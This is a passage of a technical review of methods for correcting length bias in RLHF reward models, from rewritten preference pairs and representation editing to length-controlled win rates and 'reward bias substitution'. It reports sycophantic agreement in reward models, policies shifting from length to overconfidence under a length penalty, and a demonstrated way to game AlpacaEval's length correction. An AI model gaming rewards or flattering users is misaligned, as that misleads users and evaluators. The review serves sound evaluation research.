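Rewriting answers lets researchers change length directly instead of relying on how length and quality happen to vary in the data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways, changing the length while keeping the content, or changing the content while keeping the length. A classifier checked whether each rewrite preserved the meaning.

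Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. The researchers replace A with A′, which has the same content but is about as long as B, and they also lengthen B. If the preference reverses in more than half of these tests, they treat the original preference as biased. This happened for 47% of pairs. They then train the reward model on two kinds of new pairs:

- B is better than A′.
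- A is better than A″, which is equally long but has worse content.

They applied the method to a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B and compared it with the unmodified model and with their own version of ODIN. The second column covers votes in which Chatbot Arena users preferred a clearly shorter answer. The last column shows how often a language model fine-tuned with each reward model beat Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, according to an LLM judge and after adjusting for length.

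| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Agreement with people who chose the shorter answer | Win rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Trained on rewritten pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% |

The new pairs removed most of the bias against short answers and cut the average length after fine-tuning by 45%. But guessing would also score 50% in the first two columns, so these results don't show that the reward model had learned to recognize better content. It is therefore unclear why fine-tuning with this model worked so well. The answers it scored during fine-tuning may have been easier to tell apart than those in the tests.

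Another weakness is that Kim and colleagues discarded the original preference labels and inferred new ones from how a reward model scored the rewrites. If shortening A to A′ removed a useful explanation, B may beat A′ because A′ is worse than A, not because raters had been rewarding length.

The older statistical method of varying one item would compare A with A′ directly and give them the same quality. In reward modeling, a tie label does this. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

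−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is smallest when d = 0. By contrast, the fix in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* labeled the answer with the added feature as worse, so it could teach a model to dislike length instead of ignoring it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses tie labels differently. It pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as equally good, since neither answers it. An LLM also rewrites answers to improve or degrade mainly one relevant quality, such as accuracy. The ties train the reward model not to reward features like bullet points in an irrelevant answer, but it may still reward unnecessary length in a relevant one.

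When a user asks for a specific length, such as 50 words, the reward should depend on length. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2026) adds training data meant to reduce length bias and teach models to follow length instructions.

### Editing the trained model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers h, its internal representation, before calculating a score. The researchers collect h for long and short versions of the same correct answers, subtract the average for the short versions from the average for the long ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove it from every answer:

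h′ = h − (p·h)p.

Reward models usually calculate the final score as a weighted sum, w·h, so the edit changes the score by −(w·p)(p·h). It works like a length penalty that uses the network's internal measure of verbosity, p·h, and takes its coefficient, w·p, from the model. If the model penalizes verbosity, w·p is negative and the edit raises the scores of verbose answers.

Both directions occur in practice. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models by having each choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to school mathematics problems. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, while the correct ones averaged 171 words in the short version and 477 in the long one. The table shows how often the models chose correctly.

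| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, so its 83.7% came from favoring length. The four newer models, by contrast, often chose a wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent length bias, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

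This test makes a weaker assumption than most others, which is that a correct long answer should beat a wrong one, even if it is worse than the short version. The edit narrowed the difference for every model, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not significant. It had little effect on the newer models' accuracy with short answers, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

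The same technique worked well for expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the edit almost eliminated this drop.

### Correlations across prompts and within a prompt

Fine-tuning compares answers to the same prompt, but many length corrections measure the correlation between reward and length across answers to different prompts. This correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlation within a prompt. The covariance of reward and length across all answers equals the average covariance within each prompt plus the covariance of the prompts' average rewards and average lengths. If some prompts receive both longer answers and higher rewards, a correction can bring the total covariance to zero by making the reward favor shorter answers to the same prompt.

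Fein and colleagues found this pattern in an earlier calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length. On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration reduced the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the number of the five reward models with a negative correlation rose from one to four. Removing the length direction reduced the average size within prompts to 0.04.

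The edited and unedited reward models each chose the best of 64 answers. The edited models' choices won 51.1% of the time on average, according to AlpacaEval's LLM judge and after adjustment for length, but only 46.2% of the time for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The direction for this test came from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt, not from rewrites of the same answer, so it could include real differences in quality, as a zero-correlation rule can.

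On mathematics problems, where Fein and colleagues could check correctness, choosing from 64 answers gave 62.8% accuracy with the edit and 62.1% without it. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The edit had little to correct in the newer models, because their rewards had almost no correlation with length within a problem.

### Biases that one direction cannot remove

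A reward model should favor agreement when the user is right but not when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues tried to remove a direction for agreement, but this often reduced agreement in both cases. On general knowledge questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B would have answered correctly without a suggestion, a wrong suggestion changed its choice 50% of the time before the edit and 36% after. But on questions it would have answered incorrectly, the share of correct suggestions it accepted fell from 83% to 37%.

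The reward models' internal representations help explain why agreement differs from length. A simple linear classifier separated long from short answers almost perfectly in four of the five models. Removing one direction from the representations made the classifier much worse, in some models barely better than chance. The same kind of classifier separated harmful from helpful agreement poorly even before any edit, with scores from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

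The effect of writing style was also hard to remove. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but the one between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and similarity to Qwen2.5-7B's writing reached 0.37. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction cannot fix this, because style is mixed with content and its effect depends on the prompt.

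## How to tell whether a correction worked

Researchers usually test a correction for length bias in one of three ways. They measure how well the corrected reward model predicts choices kept out of training, have an LLM judge compare the fine-tuned model's answers with another model's, or measure how strongly the rewards correlate with length. Each test can mislead when the people or models it relies on share the bias.

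### Three common tests

A successful correction can lower a reward model's accuracy on held-out human choices. Suppose one answer in each pair is better by 0.5 in log-odds, and the better answer is also the longer one half the time. Raters add 0.8 to the log-odds of the longer answer. A reward model that has learned this bias always picks the longer answer and agrees with 68% of the held-out choices, while a perfectly corrected model always picks the better answer and agrees with only 61%. As with Zhao and colleagues' method, a fall in accuracy could also mean that the correction had removed real quality.

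Checking a correction with new raters doesn't help if they share the original raters' bias. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and LLMs to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

A biased judge can also reverse a win rate. If a corrected model's answers score 0.3 higher in quality but are 200 tokens shorter, and the judge adds 0.3 to an answer's score for every 100 tokens, the better model wins only 43% of comparisons. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

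Measuring the correlation between reward and length requires no labels, but nobody knows what the correlation should be after a correction. Zero is right only if quality is unrelated to length, and matching the correlation in people's choices would restore their bias. Many corrections also reduce this correlation directly, in which case a low value shows only that the procedure ran as intended.

### Length-controlled win rates

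AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression in which model m beats the baseline on instruction x with probability

σ(r(m) − r(0) + c·tanh(Δℓ/s) + d·h(x)).

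Here r(m) and r(0) are the strengths of the two models, Δℓ is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh flattens large differences, so one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and three count as almost 1. The last term accounts for instructions that are hard for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

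The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When the researchers asked the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). But Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters are probably biased too, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias.

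The regression can estimate c because it gives each model one strength for all its answers, which are longer than the baseline's on some instructions and shorter on others. This works only if the model's longer answers are not also its better ones. Suppose a judge has no length bias, and a model ties with the baseline except when it adds a useful worked step. If those steps raise its win rate to 59%, the length-controlled rate is still 50%.

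The method also needs both long and short answers from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.85, and the length feature is about 0.9 for every answer. The log-odds could come entirely from the model's strength, which would make the controlled win rate 70%, or entirely from a length coefficient of 0.94, which would make it 50%. Both explanations fit the data about equally well, so the result depends on how strongly the fit penalizes a large length coefficient. This problem is especially likely with fine-tuned models whose answers have become much longer than the baseline's.

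Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on c because someone could exploit the correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9% after the correction. The penalty reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

Length-controlled win rates remain common, and several of the 2025 and 2026 corrections described above report them.

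### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses a similar regression on human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model as features. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so 20 extra tokens matter more between short answers than between long ones.

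Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to have more lists and the list coefficient then included part of the effect of length. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. For example, reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would attribute some of that improvement to style.

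The platform, now called Arena, has since changed its controls several times. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji counts and emotional tone, and repeated the warning that positive tone and quality may occur together. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects in search. Style-controlled text results continued in 2026, when a maintainer updated the public dataset after andreferretti's *Text style control is out of sync* reported a missing model.

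In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias. The side each answer appears on and the company behind the earlier model can both vary while the two competing models stay the same, so Arena can detect both biases from the votes.

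### Reward bias substitution

Controlling for length doesn't show whether a correction has made some other bias worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections that target a single feature. Several irrelevant features may raise the learned reward, and they often occur together. When a developer removes the reward for one of them, fine-tuning may change another. The paper calls this reward bias substitution if quality does not improve.

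The audit distribution contains the answers that researchers use to measure the bias and test the correction, such as a fixed benchmark. The policy-induced distribution contains the answers that the language model writes after fine-tuning. A correction can remove the reward's dependence on length in the audit answers but have quite different effects on the answers the trained model writes.

To classify the outcome, Lamparth and colleagues compare a model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward.

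| Change in true quality | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

### Why audit answers are not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from audit answers can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every audit answer.

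The proof uses answers with three normally distributed features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The learned reward is the sum of all three, although only quality matters. The correction removes length from this reward. The three features are unrelated in the audit answers. The four cases differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in the starting model's answers.

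By the covariance rule, removing length from the reward changes the average of another feature by −Cov(feature, length)/τ. The table shows these changes for τ = 1, assuming that every feature has a variance of 1 and that confidence is unrelated to quality.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
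| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same audit answers, rewards and correction, so their audit scores are the same. A benchmark of fixed answers contains no information about which features will occur together in the answers of a model trained later.

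The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the table has −0.5, so confidence falls instead of rising. The argument works either way, but the definition counts any change in another irrelevant feature, even a reduction that a developer would welcome.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the ranking of answers stays the same, but fine-tuning behaves as if τ had doubled. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the rewards before and after a correction.

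### When testing is enough

Researchers can tell the four outcomes apart if they also examine answers from both trained models, measuring the change in true quality and in every other irrelevant feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient, but the proof is short because these two measurements define the outcomes. The theorem does not show how to measure true quality when people and LLM judges may be biased.

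Sufficiency also depends on listing all the irrelevant features. A test that tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy can't rule out a shift towards flowery language. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

The impossibility result relies on audit answers that differ from the starting model's. If the audit answers come from the starting model and τ is known, researchers can estimate the effects of fine-tuning by weighting each answer in proportion to exp(r/τ). This works poorly when fine-tuning is strong. With τ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few answers may determine the estimate.

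The theorem shows that identical audit scores can accompany different outcomes, but not that this happens often. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the weakest language model, which suggests that the gap between scores and outcomes matters in practice.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in training by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with prompts from UltraFeedback. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four models with different random seeds at each setting.

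| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the tendency to give in to the user did not change significantly. Someone who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Fine-tuning without the penalty left stated confidence and trivia accuracy at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the changes, not fine-tuning in general.

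The trivia questions had known answers, so the measured loss of accuracy doesn't depend on a biased judge. The evidence that the bias moved from length to confidence is weaker, because stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning that the model needed, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model had no preference for confidence.

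The penalties were also very large. If the rewards are in log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a penalty of 4 would be the right correction for raters who chose the longer of two equally good answers 98% of the time when it was 100 tokens longer. Park and colleagues used the equivalent of 1 point per 100 tokens for dialogue. The experiment also did not establish that the reward model favored length to begin with. Fein and colleagues had found that newer Skywork models tended to penalize long correct answers. The result therefore shows that an excessive length penalty can do hidden damage, but not that a well-calibrated one would.

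The result also comes from one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The four seeds show that it was not an accident of a single run, but they don't show whether it holds for larger models. Ferrara and colleagues found that Markdown formatting increased with a strong length penalty in DPO, which provides some independent support.

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for features that vary together. They used 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. An LLM judge labeled whether each response supported the poster. Supportive responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not measurably do so in the training experiment.

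### A survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to certify success.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose in the trained model's answers, but the work did not track the other features needed | 12 |
| No measurement of quality in the trained model's answers | 13 |

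For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence of a decline comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues, who used five reward models to choose the best of several answers, with and without each correction. The calibration method by Huang and colleagues had nearly eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length. In the new tests, it lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. It also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 3.6 percentage points for one model. Two of the declines were larger than sampling error.

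The other method was the editing technique from *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth and Fein had helped to develop. It improved results for four of the five reward models, yet it appears in the same row as methods that did more harm. A decline "in at least one setting" is therefore a poor guide to a method's usual effect.

The 12 works in the second row may all have improved their models, even though evidence of this is missing. It is also debatable whether every detectable change in another feature should count as contamination. Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes within the range of sampling error, but that range shrinks as the test grows, so a large enough test would flag changes too small for any user to notice. A limit based on the size of the effect, which they mention as an alternative, would avoid this.

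These replies don't justify claiming that a correction removed length bias without side effects. That claim requires measuring the side effects, and none of the surveyed works measured confidence in the trained model's answers.

### An adequate test

A convincing test would start with a bias of known size in human labels. Researchers could randomly divide raters into two groups and show both the same pairs. One group would work normally, while the other would see a suggested label that always favored the longer answer. The difference between the groups' log-odds of choosing the longer answer would measure the added bias without assumptions about the answers' quality.

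The researchers would then fine-tune the same starting model on the normal labels, on the biased labels, and on the biased labels with the correction. If the correction works, the corrected model's answers should resemble those of the model trained on normal labels in length, formatting, stated confidence, sycophancy and factual accuracy. This test would show whether the method can remove a bias of known size, but it would not reveal a bias that both groups of raters share.

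People with enough time and expertise to check facts should compare the quality of the two models' answers. Their own preference about length would matter less than usual, because a successful correction would make the answers about equally long. They would need about 800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of the time.

The test should also include a case with nothing to correct. When Xu and colleagues applied their correction to an unbiased simulated judge, the share of the best answers it found fell from 86% to 79%. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families. If quality does not improve, they recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version helps, the original was too strong, but if none does, the correction may be removing something useful.

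No study described here meets all these conditions. Ferrara and colleagues come close with BA-DPO. They gave annotators a known bias, measured the trained model's own answers, and tracked both length and formatting in their test on human labels. But the biased annotators were simulated, and a reward model judged answer quality in the test on human labels. Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment tracked more kinds of side effects and used questions with known answers, but it did not introduce a known bias or use human judges.
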